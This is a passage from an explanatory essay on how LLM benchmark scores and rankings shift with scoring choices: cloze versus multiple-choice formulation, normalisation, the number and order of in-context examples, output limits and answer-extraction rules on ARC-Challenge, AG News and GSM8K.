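The short answer scores highest only without normalisation. PMI compares each answer's probability with and without the question. Including the question makes "the Moon" 20 times as likely and "the rotation of Earth" 1,000 times as likely, so the longer answer scores higher under PMI.

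On ARC-Challenge, the 15 models tested by Gu and colleagues had an average cloze score of 43.7 without normalisation, 46.4 per token, 47.3 per character and 49.0 with PMI. PMI made a larger difference on OpenBookQA, another science test, where it raised the average from 33.0 to 54.1. OLMES uses PMI for both tests.

The ranking on ARC-Challenge changed much less than the scores. Llama2-7B beat Falcon-7B by 2.6 to 6.8 points under all four methods. MPT-7B led the original OLMo-7B by 0.8 points with per-character normalization and trailed it by 0.7 with PMI, but both gaps could be due to chance.

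Normalisation can also introduce a bias. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, dividing by the number of characters favours "yes" because it is one letter longer than "no". Gu and colleagues therefore use no normalisation on BoolQ, even though dividing by characters gives some models a higher score.

### Why weak base models need cloze

In the multiple-choice formulation, a model has to choose an option, match it to its letter and output that letter. A base model can fail to do this even if it has learned that Earth's rotation causes day and night.

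The eight weakest of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice format, roughly what guessing would give. In the cloze format, the same models scored between 31% and 50%. Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B differed by 18 points in cloze, a difference that the multiple-choice scores would not show.

Gu and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU during training. Its multiple-choice score stayed near chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze score, which levelled off.

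Developers of small models therefore sometimes report cloze scores even on tests that most people score by answer letter. In the forum thread *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, the user yixinsong asked why a 1.7-billion-parameter model's published MMLU score could not be reproduced. The developers replied that they had scored whole answers instead of letters.

For strong models, cloze is less informative than multiple-choice. Llama3-70B gets 31% of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong in cloze and 6.3% in multiple-choice. Some questions make little sense without the options. In Borchmann's example, the question is which of several items has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is an elephant. Borchmann used GPT-4o to identify such questions, and it put 31% of ARC-Challenge in this group. This is a rough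 estimate because it relies on one model's classifications, but it helps explain why cloze scores stay low even for models with the relevant science knowledge.

### Should each model get the better of its two scores?

OLMES runs every model in both multiple-choice and cloze formulations and reports the higher score. One objection is that models may then be compared on different tests. For example, StableLM2-1.6B ranks above Falcon-7B, with 50.6 from multiple-choice against 49.7 from cloze, but Falcon-7B would lead by 2.4 points if both used cloze. The two formulations also measure somewhat different things, because the multiple-choice prompt lists the options, so a model can compare them and rule some out.

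Gu and colleagues reply that cloze measures the knowledge of models that have not yet learned the multiple-choice format, while multiple-choice is more realistic for those that have. Using multiple-choice for every model would leave half of them scoring near chance, and using cloze for every model would shrink the differences among the strongest. The rule is also the same for every model, with two formulations and five fixed examples, unlike in the Gemini and GPT-4 tables.

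The reply is convincing for large differences, such as Llama3-8B's lead over Falcon-7B, which holds in both formulations. It is less convincing for pairs such as StableLM2-1.6B and Falcon-7B, whose order depends on the formulation. Readers need both scores to compare such pairs, and Gu and colleagues publish both.

Smaller changes to the prompt affect scores much less. Gu and colleagues tested five models on three other benchmarks with three variants of the prompt, which changed the punctuation and wording, replaced three of the five examples, or did both. The average score over the original prompt and these three variants differed from the original score by at most 1.4 points.

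Other evaluators choose the format by model type rather than by score. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses cloze for base models and generated answers for instruction-tuned ones. Comparing the two types therefore mixes the effect of further training with the effect of the format.

A higher score is also weak evidence that a formulation is a better measure. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) criticise OLMES for choosing settings by convention and by the accuracy they produce. They instead check whether scores rise during training, whether scores clearly differ from chance, and whether the ranking of models stays stable from one stage of training to the next. Their main tests cover 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish.

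Cloze also does better by these criteria for small models. When setups differed only in formulation, cloze won 76% of comparisons and multiple-choice won 20%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Only the Norwegian and Finnish tests allowed this comparison, and three larger models are too few to establish how cloze's advantage changes with size.

The choice of setup can affect how developers train a model as well as how others rank it. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models trained on different text collections, using two plausible five-shot setups. The two rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models (Kendall's tau = −0.6), so a developer choosing training data would have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from them. The setups differed in formulation, normalisation, metric and method of combining tasks, so the reversal cannot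 be attributed to formulation alone.

### Does the best format depend on the model or the task?

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families in multiple-choice and cloze form. Without examples, the models averaged 77.8% on ARC-Challenge in multiple-choice and 41.5% in cloze. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, they averaged 34.4% in multiple-choice and 70.8% in cloze. The cloze form of HellaSwag is very close to what a language model learns in training. On each benchmark, nearly all the models scored higher in the same format, so for models of this generation the task largely determines which format gives the higher score.

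The difference between cloze and multiple-choice scores still varied enough between models to change their order. On ARC-Challenge without examples, Mistral-7B-v0.3 led Qwen3-8B-Base by 43.9 to 41.0 in cloze but trailed by 76.6 to 92.5 in multiple-choice. With one example, Qwen3-8B-Base also led in cloze, by 55.5 to 45.1. The zero-shot cloze prompt contained only the question, without the word "Answer:", so the example may have helped mainly by showing that a short answer should follow.

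Lee and colleagues then tried to choose the format separately for each question. They ran a model on training questions in both formats and labelled each question with the format that gave the correct answer. If both did, they used the format in which the model was clearly more confident, and they dropped questions without a clear winner. They trained a small classifier on these labels to choose the format for each test question.

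This added an average of only 0.25 points on ARC-Challenge compared with using each model's better format for the whole benchmark. It added 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. A classifier trained on labels that people assigned using grammatical rules lowered scores on almost every benchmark. Lee and colleagues conclude that fixed formats often underestimate what models can do.

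The large gains may have a simpler explanation. Lee and colleagues say the classifier's input includes "the index of the answer". If this means the correct answer, the classifier can exploit a model that always picks A in multiple-choice by sending only the questions whose answer is A to multiple-choice, where the model will be right, and all others to cloze.

Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% on PIQA in multiple-choice format, about what always picking A would give, and 76.7% in cloze format. Suppose the model always picks A in multiple-choice, and A is correct half the time. A classifier that used the answer index to choose multiple-choice when A is correct and cloze otherwise would then score 50 + 0.5 × 76.7, or about 88.3%. Lee and colleagues report 88.4%. The close match doesn't prove that their classifier worked this way, but the gains are not good evidence for choosing formats question by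 question until someone repeats the experiment without the answer index.

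## One classification task at six shot counts

The published ARC-Challenge scores could not isolate the effect of in-context examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested that effect by running five models on the same questions with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. The model that ranked first with no examples ranked last with two examples.

The task was AG News, in which a model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Dwivedi and Soni drew 200 articles at random from the 7,600 in the test set. Their instruction listed the four class names and told the model to reply with only the class name. Each example was an article from the training set followed by its class. They set the temperature to 0 and limited each answer to 20 tokens.

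Two of the models are commercial, Google's Gemini Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The other three are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, and its advertised size of 17 billion parameters includes only the active ones. All five models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

### Macro F1

Dwivedi and Soni report macro F1 instead of accuracy. For a single class, precision is the share of the articles the model put in that class that belong there. Recall is the share of the articles belonging to the class that the model put there. F1 combines the two:

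`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

The sample has 58 Sports articles. If a model labels 60 articles as Sports and is right about 54 of them, its precision is 54/60 = 0.90, its recall is 54/58 = 0.93 and its F1 is 0.92. A model that labelled all 200 articles as Sports would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.29 and its F1 only 0.45.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the four classes' F1 scores, so the 43 World articles carry as much weight as the 58 Sports articles.

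### The scores and the rankings

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

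These scores give the following rankings at zero, two and eight examples:

| Rank | 0 examples | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini Flash Lite | Gemini Flash Lite |
| 2 | Gemini Flash Lite | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| 3 | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Scout |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |

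The five models form ten pairs. The rankings at zero and two examples agree on four of them. In both, Gemini Flash Lite ranks above GPT-4o-mini, Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o-mini ranks above Llama 3.1 8B. The rankings disagree on the other six pairs, including all four that contain Llama 3.3 70B, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 6)/10, or −0.2. The ranking at eight examples has a tau of 0.4 with each of the other two.

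Two examples raised Gemini Flash Lite's score by 0.036 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.272, so the 70B model went from 0.021 ahead to 0.287 behind. Only three of the ten model pairs keep the same order at all six shot counts, and Gemini Flash Lite scores higher in all three.

### How much could be chance

Dwivedi and Soni estimated the uncertainty of each F1 score with a bootstrap, drawing 200 articles from their sample with replacement 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting scores. With no examples, the interval is 0.864 to 0.945 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.842 to 0.925 for Gemini Flash Lite, 0.829 to 0.921 for Scout and 0.797 to 0.888 for GPT-4o-mini. These intervals overlap, and the gap between the top two scores is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.03. A paired comparison on the same articles would be more sensitive, but Dwivedi and Soni tested only differences between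 shot counts, not between models. So it isn't clear that the 70B model is the best without examples.

Its last place with two examples is much more secure. The interval there is 0.574 to 0.694, and the next-lowest model scored 0.820. The drop from zero to two examples is far too large to come from the choice of articles. When Dwivedi and Soni randomly swapped predictions between the two conditions, fewer than one in 10,000 trials produced a difference that large. The gains of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini did not pass this test, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles. The "optimal" counts they report for these two models, two and eight, could easily be noise.

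None of these tests accounts for the choice of examples, because each count had only one set. Changing the count also changed which articles and labels the model saw. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four classes has no example, and Dwivedi and Soni did not try four, the smallest number that could cover every class. Scout's score falls, rises and falls again as the count grows. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the score depends more on the particular examples than on their number. Testing several random sets at each count would have separated the two effects.

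### The faulty extractor

The table's scores for Llama 3.3 70B come from a second answer extractor. Dwivedi and Soni found that their first one had failed on many of this model's answers:

| Examples | Failures, first extractor | F1, first extractor | F1, second extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
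| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

The second extractor failed on at most 2% of answers. The correction also changes the model's rank with no examples, where its uncorrected score of 0.796 would have put it fourth instead of first.

The paper's explanation for the failures does not match its printed code. The first extractor lowercases the output and the class names, then returns the first class name that occurs anywhere in the output. Dwivedi and Soni say it missed the answer in a long sentence that ends by classifying the article as World, in bold type after a colon. They blame the colon and the formatting. But the sentence contains the word "world", so the printed code would have found it.

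The model could not have produced that sentence under the stated 20-token limit anyway. The label comes after 19 words and three punctuation marks, which take at least 22 tokens, so the output would have ended before the label and neither extractor could have recovered it.

The second extractor is a regular expression that matches the same class names as whole words. It adds only a few other spellings of Science/Technology, such as "Science Technology". With five examples, it recovered 148 answers that the first extractor had missed. If all 148 were Science/Technology answers, at most 51 could be right, and macro F1 could not exceed about 0.52, but the reported score is 0.785.

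The first extractor that Dwivedi and Soni ran was therefore probably different from the printed one. It may have required an exact match, which would reject "World." because of the full stop. The scoring rule they describe also conflicts with their results. They write that a failed answer counts as an error against all four classes. Under that rule, 39 failures would keep every class's score below 0.60, but they report a score of 0.796 with 39 failures. The corrected scores may still be right, but checking them would require the model's raw outputs.

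The 20-token limit may also explain some of Llama 3.1 8B's low scores with zero and eight examples. Dwivedi and Soni suspect that the model gave long answers from which no label could be recovered, but they give no failure rates for it. In Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.08% with an 8-token limit to 93.18% with a 1,024-token limit. A news category needs far fewer tokens than an arithmetic solution, but a model that starts by explaining its choice can still reach the limit before naming a category.

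If the corrected extraction is sound, this particular set of two examples sharply lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score and changed the ranking. One example also helped Llama 3.1 8B a great deal, either by improving its classifications or just by making its answers readable. The data do not support the paper's broader scheme of four model types, which rests on five models and one task. The scheme also classes Scout as having a weak grasp of the task before it sees examples, although Scout scored higher than GPT-4o-mini when neither had examples.

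### What examples add to a prompt

Examples can show a model what the task is, which labels it may use and how to write its answer. Dwivedi and Soni's instruction already covered this, so a model that follows instructions well had little left to learn from the examples. It could still learn where the boundaries between classes lie, for example whether a story about a software company's profits belongs under Business or Science/Technology.

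Class boundaries probably matter more in the experiment in Huang and Wang's *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The models sorted Amazon reviews into five classes from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive", and these names don't specify how enthusiastic a "Strongly Positive" review has to be. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30, then fell to 82.6% with 50. GPT-4o rose from 71.3% to a peak of 86.6% with 40. GPT-4o-mini was half a point ahead of GPT-4o with no examples but 7 points behind with 40. All models had the same examples at each count, but as in the AG News study, there was only one set per count.

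In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of solved arithmetic examples with "xxx" to test what models take from them. Accuracy fell as they hid more, but keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing models how to end an answer, and for strong models the benefit disappeared once the researchers fixed the answer extractor. Weaker or older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, still gained from the examples after the fix, so the worked steps seem to have helped them with the arithmetic itself.

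### Why examples can lower a score

An example also shows the model a method, which may be worse than the one it would use without the example. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, with the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The study used ten random draws of examples and a separate prompt to get the final number, so answer format mattered little.

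| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| 8 examples from the dataset | 73.0 | 79.8 |
| 8 examples written by the model itself | 83.3 | 75.8 |

Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points without examples but trails it by 6.8 with eight examples from the dataset. When the eight examples are its own correct solutions, Mathstral scores almost as well as it does without examples, so the main problem seems to be the style of the dataset's short solutions rather than the number of examples. Llama, which sometimes states an answer before working it out, does better with the dataset's solutions than with its own. These results give stronger evidence than the AG News study does that examples can reverse the order of two models, because they cover 1,319 questions and many sets of examples.

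Examples without any working can do more damage. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared zero-shot and three-shot prompts on *DEEPSEA*, a benchmark for 12 Southeast Asian languages. With three-shot prompts, models scored notably lower on mathematics and science, but most scored higher on question answering and summarisation. The reasoning examples contained only final answers, while the zero-shot prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Han and colleagues suspect that the models copied the short format and skipped the reasoning. Three examples with full working would test this, but until someone tries them, the result is weak evidence about whether examples hurt reasoning in general.

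Adding more examples can also lower a score after the first few have raised it, which Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They had seven models classify software requirements as functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (such as how fast or secure it should be), with up to 160 examples. For each requirement, they chose the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then declined gradually. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

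Tang and colleagues link the turning point to how well a model handles long prompts and how relevant the examples are. Their selection method adds the most similar examples first, so later examples are less relevant and also make the prompt longer, and the experiment can't fully separate the two causes. Length alone probably doesn't explain the AG News results for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored lower with one or two examples and partly recovered with five.

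### Reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends that users describe the problem and the output format without examples. The paper gives no scores with this advice, and its own results table lists DROP, a reading-comprehension test, as 3-shot.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), a reasoning test set in altered versions of the real world, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had perfect accuracy without examples and 0.88 to 0.98 with them, depending on the world's rules. But in Huang and Wang's sentiment test, examples raised the original R1's score by more than 14 points, so "consistently" is too strong. Examples may hurt accuracy when the model already has a good method for the problem, and help when the right answer depends on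 a convention it can't infer from the instruction.

The effect of examples also varies among models that do not reason at length. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions, examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 16 points and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by about 7.

### The same examples in a different order

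Two "5-shot" runs can use the same examples in different orders. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions five times, each time with the same five examples in a different order.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (source order) | 35.8% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 51.0% |
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 1 | 48.0% |
| 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 | 69.8% |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 68.9% |

The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the 34-point spread is not due to chance. The source order, which many evaluators would use by default, gave the lowest score. Both high scores came from orders that begin with the fifth example, but five of the 120 possible orders are too few to establish a pattern.

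Reordering examples may change which letter the model tends to output or whether its answers are in the expected form, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge of history or chemistry. Verma's experiment does not show which of these two effects occurred. It also covers only one model, so it shows that order can greatly change a score, but not how order affects a comparison between models.

### A fixed count, the best count or an average

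An evaluator can give every model the same number of examples, use the best number for each, or average over several. On AG News these choices rank the models differently:

| Model | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 2 | Best count | Average of six counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.905 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.635 | 0.907 | 0.763 |
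| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.820 | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.748 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks first, second, third or last depending on the column. Dwivedi and Soni print an average of 0.681 for Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't match their six scores. Llama 3.1 8B ranks last on average either way, but the correct average puts it almost level with Scout.

A fixed count measures how well each model does with one particular prompt, which suits someone who will use that prompt whichever model they choose. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025), a test of efficient reasoning, fixes one list of examples for each count and reuses it word for word for every model. No model therefore gets clearer examples than another, though the shared list may still suit some models better.

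Pushkin and colleagues argue for setting the shot count to zero, since examples can hide what a model trained for reasoning can do. The wording of a zero-shot prompt can still change the comparison. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut Mathstral's lead over Llama from 16.5 points to 4.7.

Each model's score at its best shot count measures what a user could get by tuning the prompt. The evaluator should choose that count on questions separate from those used for scoring, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability even if the model performs equally well at all six counts. Dwivedi and Soni chose the best counts on the same 200 articles they used for scoring, so their peak scores are probably a little high. The evaluator should also test every model over the same range of counts.

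An average across shot counts is the score to expect when someone picks a count without testing it. It is less sensitive to one unlucky prompt, but it depends on which counts are included. Without the zero-shot runs, Llama 3.1 8B's average on AG News rises from 0.748 to 0.792, and the model moves from last place to third, ahead of both larger Llama models.

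## GSM8K: one set of answers, several extraction rules

In the AG News study, it was unclear exactly why the first extractor had failed. Verma ran a cleaner test of extraction on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,319 test problems once. Verma saved the responses and scored them with three extractors:

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the text | 1,192 | 90.37% |
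| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose search for an answer phrase or equation | 720 | 54.59% |

The loose rule looks for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign with a number. If it finds none of these, it takes the last number. The model's text is identical in all three rows, so the whole 35.8-point spread comes from the extraction rules.

### One response under the three rules

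Suppose a bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 of them, and the question is how many rolls are left. The model writes:

```
Rolls baked: 12 × 8 = 96
After selling 70 rolls, the bakery has 26 left.
```

The answer, 26, is correct, but only one of the rules finds it:

| Rule | What it matches | Extracted answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | "26" in the last line | 26 | 1 |
| Number after "####" | nothing | none | 0 |
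| Loose search | "= 96" in the first line | 96 | 0 |

Verma describes the loose rule in words but did not publish its code, so the example assumes that the rule accepts an equals sign followed by a number at the end of any line.

The strict rule misses the answer because the response has no hash signs. It can also fail when the model writes the hash signs but puts other text between them and the number, as in "#### Rolls left: 26". The last-number rule handles both cases and found 33 more correct answers than the strict rule. It fails when another number follows the answer.

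The loose rule differs from the last-number rule only when one of its patterns matches. It marked 472 fewer answers correct, so in at least 472 responses, more than a third of the total, a pattern matched a wrong number even though the last number was right. A rule that accepts more formats can therefore be less accurate than a strict one.

Verma did not compare the three rules with hand-labelled answers, so even 90.37% may not be Qwen3-8B's true accuracy. The last-number and strict rules are both reasonable, but their scores differ by 2.5 points. That is enough to reverse a close comparison between two models if one developer uses the last-number rule and the other uses the strict rule.

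### Responses cut off by the output limit

An extractor can't recover an answer that the model never got to write. This can happen through truncation, when the output limit stops the model before it has finished. Besides the 8- and 1,024-token limits already mentioned, Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with five others:

| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Responses that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
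| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With 8 tokens, the model got one problem right out of 1,319. Verma kept the model, the prompts and the extraction rule the same throughout.

Truncation is easy to mistake for other failures. Suppose the limit cuts off the bakery response at "After selling 70 rolls, the". The strict rule finds no answer, as it would if the model had finished but left out the hash signs. The last-number rule returns 70, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs to record why each response ended.

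A response that reaches the token limit can still be correct. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished on their own, but 51.55% were correct. In at least 140 responses, the model must therefore have given the right answer and then kept writing until it reached the limit.

In a follow-up on 512 problems, raising the response limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answers wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 on the full test changed seven answers, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

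At a limit of 512 tokens, the strict score is 92.04% in the truncation experiment but 87.87% in the extraction experiment, a difference of 55 problems. Verma lists the same model, test set, software version and sampling method for both, and does not explain the difference. The prompts or the exact form of the strict rule may have differed. The difference is larger than the 33 problems that separate the strict and last-number rules, so two scores are not comparable just because both are labelled "strict".

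A shared output limit can also distort a comparison between models, because some write much more than others. Qwen3-8B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes a separate block of reasoning before its answer. With this mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, every response reached the limit before the model started its final answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. The extractor presumably took the few correct numbers from the reasoning. With thinking mode off, the model scored 51.55% at the same limit. A table with both scores would seem to show that reasoning makes the model much worse at arithmetic.

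Verma ran into this problem in a different experiment, on whether asking for a structured output format lowers accuracy. The first results suggested that it did, by 27 points. Verma then found that thinking mode had been on by default in one of the conditions, and that the limit had cut off responses in that condition before the answer. With thinking mode off, asking for the format lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it.

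### How an extractor made examples look useful

The extraction rule can also change how much in-context examples appear to help. Cheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, and two older models. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a result. But common evaluation frameworks, including OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, score GSM8K by taking the last number in the response as the answer.

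The two conventions often give the same result, but they can differ. Suppose a model writes "The bakery has `\boxed{26}` of its 96 rolls left." The boxed answer is correct, but the last-number rule returns 96. The solved examples in the few-shot prompts end with "So the answer is" and the number. If a model copies this ending and stops there, the last-number rule extracts its answer.

Cheng and colleagues changed the extractor to read the number in the box and rescored the zero-shot responses. They give exact scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-72B:

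| Prompt and extractor | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples, original extractor | 95.75% | 90.52% |
| No examples, original extractor | 91.58% | 84.69% |
| No examples, corrected extractor | 95.83% | 90.27% |

With the original extractor, eight examples appear to add 4.2 points for the instruction-tuned model and 5.8 for the base model. After the correction, zero-shot prompting is 0.08 points ahead for the instruction-tuned model and 0.25 behind for the base model. Nearly all of the measured gain therefore came from the examples leading the models to write answers in a format the extractor could read.

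The new order for the instruction-tuned model depends on a single problem out of 1,319. The two scores also come from different extractors, because Cheng and colleagues did not correct the few-shot score in this comparison. Extracting the boxed answer might have raised that score too.

Later experiments used the corrected extractor for every prompt and included several ways of choosing the examples. For the stronger models, few-shot scores were mostly equal to or lower than the zero-shot score. The few higher scores reported for different numbers of examples were only about 0.2 points ahead.

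Their error counts for Llama 3.1 8B show that such a difference means little. The model got 91 problems wrong both with and without examples, another 92 only without them, and another 91 only with them. The two accuracies differ by one problem, although about half of the errors in each setting are on problems the model solved in the other. The standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point. These results are good evidence that examples add little for such models on GSM8K, but not that zero-shot prompting is better.

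The paper's general claim that examples do not help strong models is also circular, because Cheng and colleagues define a strong model in an appendix as one that scores higher without examples than with them. The more informative result is that some weaker and older models still gained from examples after the correction.

### When the extractor changes the order of models

Verma's extraction experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a different rule would change a ranking. A ranking would change only if a rule misread some models' answers more often than others'.

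This happened in a comparison by Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, which presents an evaluation library called AuditKIT. Three models classified the sentiment of 100 items from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. AuditKIT first compared each whole response with the reference label, after light normalisation. It then used a regular expression to pick the label out of the response:

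| Model | Whole response | Extracted label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.58 | 0.91 |

A response such as "The sentiment of this sentence is positive" fails the first test and passes the second. Llama-2-13b-chat evidently wrote many responses like this. Extraction raised its score by 33 points and narrowed its gap with Llama-3.1-8B from 35 points to 2. Llama-2-13b-chat stayed in last place, but Qwen2.5-14B overtook Llama-3.1-8B for first.

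The differences that remain after extraction are not statistically significant. If we treat the scores as independent, Qwen's 3-point lead over Llama-3.1-8B is about one standard error, and its 5-point lead over Llama-2-13b-chat is about 1.4. Arora and colleagues did not keep the scores for individual items, so a paired comparison isn't possible. Their data don't show which model is best, or that the three are equally good. The 35-point difference in the first column is far too large to be chance, but it mostly measures whether a model replies with a bare label.

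Llama-2-13b-chat's score of 0.58 is useful if another program reads the response and accepts only "positive" or "negative", because the model then fails 42% of the time. The score is misleading only as a measure of how well the model recognises sentiment.

AuditKIT applied the same extraction rule to all three models in each column of the table. That alone does not make a comparison fair, because the rule must also extract answers about equally well from each model's responses.

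The scorer could not handle the response format of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so Verma excluded the affected accuracy figures.

Examples can make responses harder to use as well as easier. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60.08% | 83.73% |
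| With examples | 16.08% | 8.63% |

The larger model leads by almost 24 points without examples and trails by more than 7 with them. Both few-shot scores are below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing on these five-option questions. Poor reasoning alone would not normally push a model so far below chance. Cheng and colleagues report that the models repeated themselves or wrote illogical text when given examples, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. The reversed order therefore probably reflects which model failed in this way more often, and is weak evidence of which is better at legal reasoning.

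### Separating misread answers from wrong ones

One way to reduce extraction failures is to try several rules in order. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses such a sequence for GSM8K:

1. Take the text after the last "####".
2. Otherwise, take the contents of the last `\boxed{}`.
3. Otherwise, look for a phrase such as "the answer is".
4. Otherwise, look for a whole number with a comma, such as 12,000.
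5. Otherwise, take the last number.

This sequence returns the right answer for the bakery response, where only the fifth rule applies. It also returns the boxed answer when another number follows the box. But the order of the rules can cause new errors. Suppose a model writes, "The factory made 1,200 toys and sold 450, so 750 are left." The fourth rule applies before the fifth, so the extractor returns 1,200. The last-number rule alone would have returned 750.

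Even a correctly extracted answer can fail to match the reference. Cheng and colleagues found a response of "100 cents" where the reference was 1 dollar, and "2:00" where it was 2. They found only one or two cases of each kind on GSM8K. Such mismatches matter more where numbers have large units. Arora and colleagues scored answers about Nvidia's annual report by comparing the first number in the response with the first in the reference. This rule fails when one is "$26.97 billion" and the other is "26,974 million". Two Llama models scored 0.38 and 0.41 by this rule, but 0.83 and 0.87 when a third Llama model judged the answers. The third model may have accepted some wrong answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rule rejected many correct ones. Software that checks mathematical equivalence can accept different forms of the same number, though it needs testing too.

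The most direct check is to read the responses. In a test on 50 GSM8K problems, the researchers behind *GEMS* (2026) inspected every response that their script had marked wrong and sorted them into three groups:

- In an extraction bug, the correct answer was clearly present but the script missed it. The researchers counted these responses as correct.
- In a loop truncation, the response reached the 8,000-token limit without a final answer. They counted these as errors.
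- In a genuine computation error, the response had a clear final answer with the wrong value.

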